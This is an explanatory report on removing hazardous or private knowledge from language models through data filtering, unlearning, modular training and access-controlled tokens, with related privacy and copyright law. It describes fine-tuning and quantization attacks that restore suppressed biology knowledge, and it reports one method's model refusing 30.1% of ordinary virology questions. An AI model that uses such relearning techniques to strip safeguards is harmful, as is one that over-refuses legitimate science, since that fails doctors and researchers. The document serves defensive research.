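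Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. They overstate its effect when they describe it as enough to reverse the filter, since O'Brien reported that the models still performed well below the unfiltered one afterwards. Even so, Maiwald and O'Brien agree that filtering does not stop a capable person who has the missing data. It may work better against someone with no experience of training models, or when the missing data is hard to obtain.

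A model may not always need to relearn harmful knowledge. Scale AI, describing joint work with Princeton University and others, reported that such knowledge can persist in the inner layers of a biological model trained on filtered data, where common techniques can recover it. This may be because the model can learn some properties of the excluded viruses from related organisms left in the data.

### When is filtering worth it?

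The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because users can remove most other safeguards. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities, describes careful selection of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". It also suggests that developers share filters for abuse images and weapons protocols, since no company gains from having such material in its corpus. But it acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which kinds of capabilities can be prevented by filtering.

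Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has said that the company considered filtering out material on chemical and biological weapons but decided against relying on it. Removing only the most specific material had little effect, and removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful for science. Anthropic gave no figures, so this judgement is hard to compare with the better results in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* checked for side effects with general multiple-choice tests, which might not detect a loss that a working virologist would notice.

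A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. One reader of O'Brien's forum post replied that a model with a good grasp of physics and chemistry could figure out how to build a bomb without having read any instructions. The small models in these experiments probably could not do that. The strongest models of late 2026 reason far better, and the published filtering experiments do not test models that strong. But weapons work depends partly on practical details that are difficult to deduce from general principles, and a filter could still make those harder to get.

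Filtering also doesn't protect against material that reaches the model later. Many models can now search the web, so they may find a protocol that a developer removed from the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, helped with supplied material, but none of the defences they tested held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

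This matters less for the patient's medical record. Someone who can paste the record into a prompt already has it, so the model adds little harm. With the virology protocol, the danger is that the model will explain the steps and correct the user's mistakes. Filtering is therefore better suited to keeping a model from revealing private facts than to keeping it from helping people use public ones. However, a model that searches the web could find the patient's record there too.

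Deleting a page from one company's corpus leaves every other copy in place, which weakens the protection in both cases. An attacker who finds that one open-weight model lacks information about virology can download another. A shared filter would help, but only for models that developers have not yet released.

The benefits of filtering are less clear for a closed model, which runs only on its developer's servers. The developer can block dangerous prompts and answers, suspend users, and improve these defences without training a new model. It can also offer more knowledge to approved biologists than to the public, which is difficult if the model never learned it. Filtering would still help if a user got past the other defences or someone stole the weights. It is probably worthwhile for material with little legitimate use, such as abuse images and live passwords. For dual-use biology, the developer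 can reasonably argue for relying mainly on other controls.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Most leading AI companies do at least basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents that OpenAI, Google and Meta published in 2024 and 2025. Companies differ a good deal in what they disclose about their filtering.

Amazon's letter to the Senate is unusual because it gives an error rate, which covers one kind of illegal image. Amazon sent the letter two weeks after the committee's chairman asked about the company's reports.

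Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the data filtering for a large open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicates, because a model is more likely to memorize text that is repeated in its training data. It also filtered out sexual and similar material, and removed or redacted personal information. The report does not give the amount removed or how often the filters were wrong.

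The report describes no filter for weapons-related text, but says that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". Beam answered 52% of questions correctly on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Reflection AI judged that releasing the model would add little risk, partly because comparable open-weight models already exist. Two of the twelve open-weight models it compared with Beam scored higher on the same test. The company relies on training Beam to refuse or redirect dangerous requests, which the model does 88.9% of the time on average across types of harm. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove that training.

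Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Biologists already classify viruses by the organisms they infect, so an outsider can understand this rule and check it against a list of the training data. Language model developers have no such classification for hazardous text, and a statement that a developer "filters harmful content" could describe anything from applying a short list of banned words to removing a twelfth of the corpus.

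## Can material be deleted once a model has learned it?

Every filter misses something, and a developer may not discover the mistake until after training. Suppose a patient finds their medical scan in a public dataset and asks a company to delete it. The company can erase its copies in minutes if it can find them, but removing the scan's effect on a model it has already trained is much harder.

### Where the record might be

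An agency's five-year limit applies to messages in a database. A developer that wanted a similar limit would first have to decide what the limit would cover.

| What the developer holds | Could someone find the patient's record in it? | What deletion would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | Yes, by web address or hash | Erasing the file and its back-ups |
| Cleaned corpus | Yes, if the developer recorded where each item came from | Erasing the item and any copies converted for training |
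| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Not as a separate item | Discarding every checkpoint saved after the model trained on the record |
| Final weights | Not as a separate item, though the model may reproduce it | Retraining the model or altering its weights |
| Later models trained on this model's answers | Not as a separate item | Finding out which answers contained the record and which models learned from them |

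Back-ups are easy to overlook. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026), in a copyright case against the music generator Suno, records that the company had also saved back-up copies of its training data.

Developers often train a new model partly on an older model's answers. A patient's record would reach the new model only if some of those answers contained it. Skill in virology could transfer more easily, through thousands of ordinary answers that no one would think to delete.

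### How much do models memorize?

The simplest test of memorization gives a model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the rest. A model can pass this test by guessing, since almost any language model will complete "the Federal Bureau of" correctly, whichever documents it was trained on. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) applied a stricter test that accounts for how predictable the missing words were. When those words were a short name, as many as 90% of the completions that had seemed memorized failed the stricter test.

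Another test compares models trained with and without a passage. If both predict the passage equally well, training on it made no difference. Training a new model for every passage would cost too much, so some researchers leave out whole groups of passages at once, according to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025).

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorization. The survey reports that memorization rises faster than the number of copies, and that models seldom memorize passages that appear only a few times. Larger models memorize more, and each tenfold increase in size adds roughly the same amount. They also need fewer repetitions, as *FictionalQA* (2025) notes. Removing duplicates reduces memorization and often improves the model, but *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that models can also piece a passage together from several texts that only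 partly overlap.

A model can memorize almost all of a book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models with eleven copyrighted books and measured how much of each book the models reproduced nearly word for word. Most attempts recovered 10% or less. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, produced almost the entire text of two of the books, including 95.8% of one.

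Popular books probably appear on the web many times, in quotations and pirated copies, whereas the patient's scan may be on a single page. A model is therefore much less likely to reproduce the scan. It could still do so, because the prior-aware study found some memorized passages that occurred only once in the training data.

Memorization matters less for the virology protocol. A model that has learned from hundreds of related papers may be able to explain the method in its own words, and removing one paper would hardly change that. Someone worried about weapons therefore wants the developer to remove an ability rather than a particular record, which is what the patient wants removed.

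### Starting again

Retraining from scratch without the record is the most reliable remedy, but no company will train a large model again for one patient.

Saved checkpoints help mainly when deletion requests are rare. A developer could go back to the last checkpoint before the model trained on a record that must be deleted, and continue from there without it. If the record came at a random point in training, the developer would have to repeat half the work on average. With ten records scattered at random, the first would come about an eleventh of the way through on average, so the developer would have to repeat roughly 90% of the work.

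Another approach is to divide the corpus into separate parts, or shards, train a model on each, and combine the models' predictions when someone uses the system. With 20 equal shards, deleting one record means retraining one model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. This saving also shrinks as deletion requests accumulate, because 20 randomly placed records would fall in about 13 different shards on average.

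The larger drawback is that each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. That may be acceptable for a program that sorts photographs into categories, but a language model needs a very large corpus to perform well. Running 20 models for every prompt would also be expensive. Shards make more sense for fine-tuning, where a hospital could train a small add-on for each set of records and discard that add-on if the patients withdrew consent.

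### What unlearning changes

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. The developer prepares a "forget set" of text to suppress and a "retain set" of text that the model should still handle normally. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, describe a broad class of methods that adjust the weights to make this total as small as possible:

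*total loss = suppression loss on the forget set + λ × retention loss on the retain set*

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which determines how much weight the retain set gets.

A method called gradient difference uses the ordinary training loss as its retention loss. For each word, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6. The suppression loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed, so reducing the total makes the forget set less probable. If the patient's record names a rare disease after the words "diagnosed with", the software adjusts the weights until that name becomes an unlikely continuation.

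The reversed loss can fall without limit, so if λ is too small, training may continue until the model can no longer write sensibly about anything. The model keeps the material it was supposed to lose if λ is too large.

A widely used method called RMU disrupts the model's internal signals when it processes the forget set, instead of working directly on word probabilities. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) applied it to a model with 14 billion weights. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 22.9%, slightly below the score expected from guessing. Its average score on tests of ordinary biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell from 79.7% to 72.7%.

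The results on open questions were less reassuring. The altered model answered 91.2% of the hazardous questions incorrectly, but 13.8% of its answers still contained procedures, quantities or other details that at least one of three AI judges rated as actionable, compared with 45.0% for the original model. Some of those details were presumably wrong, and Lee and colleagues were comparing RMU with their own method. Even so, a low score on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence that an attacker could get nothing useful from a model.

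Lee and colleagues' own method leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. They mark hazardous sentences with a special token during training, then train the model to give the hazardous answer after that token and to refuse without it. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the dangerous questions. This conflicts with Rathi and Radford's finding that models trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better. The two experiments covered different subjects, so the disagreement is unresolved. Lee and colleagues' method is meant only for closed models, since anyone with the weights could try to retrieve the hazardous answers.

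### How quickly the material comes back

A small amount of fine-tuning can reverse unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment by Lucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, all unrelated to the hazardous subject, restored most of the hazardous abilities that the unlearning method RMU had removed. Fine-tuning on virology papers might teach a model virology again, but ten unrelated examples cannot, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

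According to Li and colleagues, this happens because unlearning usually suppresses the model's current answers without limiting how easily further training can change them. Two models that give identical answers can still differ in how fast they learn the forbidden material.

Unlearning can also fail without an attacker. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) fine-tuned models for 200 steps after unlearning, and none of the unlearning methods it tested was robust. The newest method held up fairly well when the fine-tuning text was ordinary encyclopedia articles, but not when the text was related to the forgotten subject. The related texts included harmless papers on virology and biology, so a hospital that fine-tuned such a model on medical literature might restore dangerous knowledge by accident. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can cheaply apply the unlearning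 again after each round of fine-tuning, but a developer cannot do this for an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

Suppressed material can also return when developers compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which they often do so that it runs on cheaper equipment. *DurableUn* (2026) studies this effect and also reports a test of fine-tuning on 200 unrelated examples. After 50 steps, a model altered with an older method rose from 0.028 to 0.436 on a measure of how much forgotten material it could produce. A model altered with a new method fell from 0.040 to zero. But with the same settings, the new method apparently scored only 0.045 on the material it was supposed to retain, so its resistance may come partly from damage to the model.

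Other methods published in 2026 slow the recovery but do not prevent it:

- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slower recovery than with three older methods, but its models were still easier to restore than one retrained without the material.
- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that consistently reduced how much knowledge came back.
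- *BLADE* (2026) reports that its new method and a leading rival both suffered after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten text.

These tests are mild. The attack in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses 50 documents and at most 500 steps, which suits the paper's aim of measuring how little training it takes to recover the material. A stronger attack would recover more. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, still had a clear effect after far longer fine-tuning.

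Unlearning might protect the patient well enough if the model is closed. Outsiders cannot alter the weights unless the company offers fine-tuning as a service, and the company can also block answers that contain the patient's name. The published unlearning methods are too easy to reverse to be adequate for virology in an open-weight model.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took roughly the position that model weights never contain personal data. It argued that a language model is anonymous in isolation, as LexBlog explains. If that were right, the patient would have no right to have anything deleted from the weights.

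The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, disagreed that December. Gilbert + Tobin's *Training and deploying AI within the GDPR framework* quotes the board's opinion that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, from which someone might extract it. A developer that wants regulators to treat a model as anonymous must show that the chance of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends on the model itself and on how well the developer has tested it for memorization.

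Whether a model counts as anonymous may also depend on who holds it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, state that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. For example, a developer that still has the training corpus can check whether a name in the model's answer belongs to a real patient.

Techzine's *EU declares when an LLM may use personal data* reported that regulators would probably prohibit the use of an unlawfully trained model unless its developer properly anonymized it. *AI development meets GDPR*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, describes a more flexible rule under which another company that deploys the model should carry out an appropriate assessment. In both accounts, anonymizing the model makes a large difference.

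A second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers a situation much like incidental collection. European law generally prohibits companies from processing health data and some other sensitive data without a specific exemption. The board thinks a more lenient standard could apply to "incidental and residual" data, which a developer did not intend to collect and took measures to avoid. In return, the developer must delete the data from its datasets as soon as someone identifies it, and must try to stop the model from revealing it.

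The board concedes that, with current technology, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". It asks developers to filter outputs first and to consider unlearning in the longer term. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticizes the gap between what the board admits and what it still requires. But the draft is fairly realistic on this point, because it asks for deletion when a developer can find the record and for restrictions when the developer can't.

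### Is a memorized song a copy?

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music licensing organisation, in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that the court held memorization within GPT-4 and GPT-4o to be unauthorized copying in itself, even if the models held the lyrics only as probability values. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court did not apply the European exception for text and data mining because a lasting copy in the finished model no longer serves any analysis of data.

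The High Court in London reached a different result that same month in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. The judge found that the model's weights are the product of learned patterns and "do not store an infringing copy", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's challenge in the Court of Appeal in 2026.

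The Munich court repeated its view in July 2026 in a case about music. GEMA's staff and lawyers had typed the lyrics, title and style of six songs into Suno, without describing the melodies. They entered one prompt 176 times and another four times. Conventus Law explains that the court ruled out chance and leading prompts, so the melodies must have come from the model. The court considered one matching output for each song sufficient.

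That inference is stronger for a melody than for a short name, which a model can often guess. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that the court in the OpenAI case treated statistical patterns as fixed copies. But if a model can reliably produce a whole song, the song's owner has little reason to care how the weights encode it. The London and Munich rulings applied different laws to different evidence. A court could find, without contradicting itself, that one model contains a copy of a much-repeated song and that another contains no copy of a particular photograph.

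These rulings could still be overturned. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI decision is under appeal, and CMS notes that the Suno judgment is not yet final.

### Orders against models

The Suno judgment orders the company to stop holding the songs in a model's parameters in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Suno served German users from computers in Germany, so the order affects the copies of the model there. It also restricts offering the models to people in Germany. It does not require Suno to destroy the weights everywhere, and the company could probably comply by withdrawing the two versions concerned from the German market.

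The US Federal Trade Commission went further in a 2021 settlement that required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had built with its users' photos. This resembles the NSA's mass deletion of call records in 2018. Everalbum's models were small and specialised. Ordering a developer to destroy a leading language model because of one person's medical record would be disproportionate, but it might be reasonable if the developer had knowingly trained the model on millions of stolen records.

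### What could have an expiry date?

Model weights do not contain separate records, so a developer cannot apply a purge list to them, but can set expiry dates for a whole corpus or a whole model.

A developer could delete the raw crawl a fixed time after the last training run that used it. If the crawl contained a patient's records, this would protect them from thieves and curious employees, but it would leave the model's weights unchanged.

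The strongest reason to keep the corpus is that a developer needs it to retrain the model with the patient's record removed, which is the most reliable way to correct the model. Auditors also need the corpus to check whether a particular record was included or to estimate how much a filter missed. Researchers need it to measure memorization, and unlearning requires examples of the text to suppress.

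Courts may also require a company to keep data. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company might need them as evidence. The order covered users' conversations, not training data, but a dispute over training data could lead to a similar order. Allowing only people working on the case to access the data, as the NSA does under a litigation hold, would limit the harm.

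A developer could also delete the text but keep a record of each item's web address, hash, collection date and filter decision. An auditor could then check whether an exact copy of the patient's scan had been in the corpus. But the auditor could not search for hazardous text that nobody had yet identified, and the developer could not retrain the model from hashes.

How long to keep material should depend on what it contains. Each extra copy of the scan gives someone another chance to expose it, so a short retention period makes sense. An extra copy of a published virology paper adds little danger, and researchers may need it to improve the filter. Illegal images should be removed immediately, unless the law requires keeping them as evidence.

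Retiring models on a schedule would let developers act on deletion requests in batches. To delete a patient's record, for example, a developer would remove it from the corpus now, block it in the current model's answers, and leave it out when training the replacement. This works only if the developer trains the replacement from scratch, because some of the record's influence may carry over if the developer starts from the old weights or trains on the old model's answers.

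Retiring a model from public use also does not delete it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly so that researchers could still study them. A patient whose record was in the training data would have to rely on the company to restrict access to those weights. If the model was open-weight, other people could keep using their own copies after the developer retired it.

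## Can dangerous knowledge be kept in a separable part of a model?

When the NSA masks the Ohio woman's name in a report, it can still give the name to a reader who shows a need for it. Filtering and unlearning, by contrast, are meant to keep knowledge of virology from everyone who uses the model, including doctors and vaccine researchers. Several research groups have tried to build something closer to masking, in which the model learns virology but the developer can withhold it from ordinary users and restore it for approved ones.

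A name is easy to mask because an editor can see where it is on the page. Nobody can locate virology knowledge that way in an ordinary model, since many of the weights that help with virology also help with cooking and French. A developer who wants to detach that knowledge later has to influence where the model stores it.

### Gradient routing

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token of a passage and the software calculates the loss, a measure of the model's error. In the backward pass, the software calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

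Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these adjustments according to what the passage contains. The software calculates gradients backwards, from the model's output towards its input. The gradient at any processing unit *v* is therefore a sum of contributions from the units *u* that receive its signal. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a factor α (alpha):

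*routed gradient at v = sum over all u of (α × routed gradient at u × effect of v on u)*

Training is ordinary if α is always 1, but when α is 0, no correction passes from *u* back to *v*. The developer sets α separately for each passage, or even each token. For a virology paper, the developer could set it to 0 for every unit in a layer except a reserved group, so that most of what the layer learns from the paper goes into that group. The forward pass does not change, so the model can still use everything it has learned about language and chemistry to predict the next word of the paper. After training, the developer can delete the reserved units.

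Labelling a few words can be enough to separate a wider subject. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal signal. Related words that they hadn't routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became closely tied to that position. They call this absorption. They think that units trained on labelled text also help to predict similar unlabelled text, so the model makes fewer mistakes on that text and its other weights have less to learn from it.

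They also tried virology, in a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units at first hurt the model's predictions slightly more on ordinary web text than on hazardous biology, so they repaired the model with a little ordinary training. They then tried to restore the biology by training on two documents. Afterward, the model's probability for the correct next token was typically about 17% lower than before deletion on hazardous biology and 3% lower on ordinary text. The result was nearly the same when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens. But the effect was modest, and training on two documents is a very weak attack.

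### Coping with wrong labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with a method called selective gradient masking. (A mask here is a pattern of zeros applied to gradients, and has nothing to do with identities.) They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and sort the training text into three groups:

- When a classifier confidently labels text as unwanted, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
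- When the classifier confidently labels text as harmless, the software switches off the reserved weights, and the rest of the model predicts and learns without them. This prepares the model to work after the developer deletes those weights.
- When the label is uncertain, the whole model predicts and learns as usual.

Suppose the classifier fails to recognize a virology protocol. Under ordinary filtering, the protocol stays in the corpus and the whole model learns from it. Under selective gradient masking, it is grouped with the uncertain text. By then the reserved weights have learned a good deal of virology from correctly labelled papers, so they contribute much of the model's prediction of the protocol and receive much of the correction. Shilov and colleagues found that the reserved weights changed far more in response to unlabelled text on the unwanted subject than to other text. The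 remaining weights changed by similar amounts for both kinds, so the size of the changes does not fully explain why the method works.

The researchers measured how much unwanted knowledge ends up outside the reserved weights by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. Larger models leaked less, though the largest tested had only 64 million weights.

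Spanish is much easier to separate from English than weapons-relevant virology is from medicine. The researchers also chose the unlabelled text at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss documents that differ from the ones it catches. It might miss a protocol with unusual vocabulary, and the model might then store what it learns from that protocol outside the reserved weights.

Their second test was more realistic. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. As intended, the model trained with selective gradient masking was worse at biology than either filtered model. It was also better at the related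 sciences than the more strictly filtered one. Its general knowledge suffered about as much as if the researchers had cut training compute by 5% or 6%.

The model's knowledge of biology was also hard to restore. It took fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one, the same as for the strictly filtered model. A model altered with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million. The first model may have recovered slowly partly because it was slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less strictly filtered model whose general knowledge was equally weak, the two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages.

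### A module for each subject

A hospital might need a model that knows virology but not hacking techniques, and a security company might need the reverse. A developer could train a separately filtered model for each customer, but training even one leading model is extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tried to get the same result from one training run, using a method they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic.

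Every layer of a language model contains a block of units that transforms the signal passing through it. GRAM keeps one large "core" block and adds a small module beside it for each dual-use subject. If *h_in* is the signal entering this part of the layer and *h_out* is the signal leaving it, then:

*h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)*

*E₁* is the core, and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is a switch set to 0 or 1, and the core's switch is always 1. To serve a hospital, the developer sets the virology module's switch to 1 and the other modules' switches to 0.

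The training rule depends on the type of text. For a batch of general text, the core always predicts and learns. In some of these batches, the software also switches on and trains one module, chosen at random, so that the model handles general text well whichever modules are on. For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module predict together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns with a probability the developer chooses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest case, in which the core never learns from dual-use text. In the realistic tests, Roland and colleagues let it learn from half of those batches.

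They report results as a "compute ratio", which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data:

*compute ratio = training step at which the ordinary model reached the same loss ÷ step at which it reached its final loss*

A ratio of 1 on virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as the fully trained ordinary model does. A ratio of 0.6 means it predicts them only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. This does not mean the model has 60% of the knowledge, because a model improves quickly early in training and slowly later.

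In a small test on children's stories, choosing a probability that gave stronger separation also made the model worse at the topics its users were allowed to have. When the core never learned from the special topics, the ratio was 0.69 for topics the researchers had switched off and 0.88 for those left on. When the core always learned from them, the ratios were 0.89 and 1.04.

### Virology, hacking and nuclear physics

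The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text from web pages, code and scientific papers. Roland and colleagues added about 40 million tokens in each of four areas: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They included general papers from one of the same sources in the core data so that the modules would learn the subjects and not just how scientific papers look.

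Filtering required five training runs to produce five versions of the model, one with no specialist subject and four with one subject each. GRAM produced all five from one run, using about as much computing as training a single ordinary model. Its versions performed about as well as the filtered models on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects. The four modules together added about 200 million weights.

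The researchers also simulated an attack by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from each subject it was supposed to lack. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. In their test on children's stories, the attack raised the ratio for a removed topic from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. With an unlearning method, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so the attack restored almost all of the removed knowledge.

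Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more data for the larger ones. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, those without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models on virology, and the attack recovered less. This is encouraging, but the attack used half a million tokens at every size, while the training data grew. That was about 1.3% of the virology text for the model with 800 million weights, but only about 0.2% for the one with 5 billion, and a determined attacker could use more. The researchers also trained only one GRAM model at each of the two largest sizes. The largest did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, which they attribute to their training settings.

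A simpler method did as well as GRAM in the main tests. It trains one model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each dual-use subject. GRAM did better when the researchers switched on all four modules at once. Its virology performance stayed the same, whereas the add-ons interfered with one another. GRAM's four modules also combine freely to give 16 versions of a model, which would take 16 training runs with filtering.

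GRAM also did better when half of the training text had no labels. In models with 400 million weights, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or add-ons. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Labels were again missing at random, and Roland and colleagues list less random errors as a question for future work.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

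Selective gradient masking and GRAM both require a developer to train a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, October 2026) describes an attempt to separate hazardous knowledge in models that other people had already trained. The method works on "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The largest model in the paper, the open-weight Qwen3.5, has 35 billion weights and 256 experts per layer, of which the router picks eight for each token.

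The method has three steps:

1. The researchers count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every layer they copy the eight experts with the biggest difference, and weaken the originals.
2. They continue training. Hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts, with the copies switched off. An additional penalty teaches the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere.
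3. They delete the copies to make a public version, then apply a light round of the unlearning method RMU to what is left.

Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Deleting the copied experts lowered the score only to 62.9%, and the unlearning step was needed to bring it down to 32.4%, fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. The experts still mattered, because putting them back into the cleaned model raised the score to 80.8%, so approved users would lose little. In another model, deleting randomly chosen experts instead of the copied ones made almost no difference.

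Developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions before they release it, and this can undo unlearning. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned with the copied experts in place, then deleted those experts. The public version of Qwen3.5 then scored 42.8% on hazardous biology, compared with 78.3% for a version that went through unlearning alone. The public versions of the two other models they tried scored 41.3% and 55.0%.

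Someone who downloads the public version cannot put the copied experts back before fine-tuning, so a different experiment in the same paper is closer to their situation. Jin and colleagues took the reduced model that had scored 32.4% and fine-tuned it directly on the same instruction data, with the life-science sections removed. Its score rose to 63.0%, which is more worrying for an open-weight release than the 42.8% figure. Much of the knowledge must have stayed in the remaining weights, as with ordinary unlearning.

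The method also removed some useful knowledge. Before the instruction training, Qwen3.5's score on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of such losses. The method separated cybersecurity knowledge more cleanly. The broad score fell by less than two points, and the score on hazardous questions stayed near the level of random guessing after fine-tuning.

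### A token that unlocks the answers

Token Inoculation, the special-token method that Lee and colleagues published in July 2026 and compared with RMU, leaves hazardous knowledge throughout the weights instead of separating it.

The software first scores each sentence in a collection of papers on hazardous biology by its wording, giving high scores to sentences about manipulating organisms and low scores to those about treating patients. It then puts the token before the high-scoring sentences, about 40% of the total, and the model trains on the marked text. Lee and colleagues then fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token just before the answer, and on 500 of those questions with a refusal and no token.

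The developer's servers can insert the token at the start of the model's answer, where a user cannot write. Putting the token in the question did not make the model more likely to answer hazardous questions. It refused 88.8% of them, compared with 86.3% without the token. When the servers split the typed token into ordinary fragments, the model refused 97.3%.

In a model with 14 billion weights, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. The lower score is below the guessing rate because the model refused many of the questions. Lee and colleagues also asked the questions without answer options. The model refused 87.9% of them, and 6.9% of its replies contained actionable details, half the share for RMU.

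The model also refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions in the open-ended test, while the original model refused none. A model trained only to refuse, without being taught the hazardous answers, refused 48.2%. The first model's share of correct answers on the virology questions fell only from 34.3% to 29.5%, so the original probably got many of the refused questions wrong. A doctor would still find that many refusals frustrating.

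### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Where the hazardous knowledge sits | What happens if someone steals the weights | Largest model tested | Cost to benign use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | Mostly in a reserved part of every layer | The full model gives the thief everything; the reduced model needs about as much retraining as a filtered one | 254 million weights | General knowledge suffers as if training had 5–6% less computing |
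| GRAM | Mostly in one module per subject | The full model gives the thief every module; the reduced model resists a small attack about as well as a filtered one | 5 billion weights | Little effect on general text, but users without a module also lose its legitimate uses |
| Removable experts | Partly in added experts and partly in the rest of the model | The full model gives the thief everything; ordinary fine-tuning can bring much of it back in the reduced model | 35 billion weights | Broad academic score falls from 82.4% to 77.2% on Qwen3.5, mostly in biology and health |
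| Token Inoculation | Throughout the weights | The thief gets the knowledge and can insert the token | 14 billion weights | The model refuses 30.1% of ordinary virology questions |

The costs are not directly comparable, because the researchers removed different subjects and measured the results in different ways.

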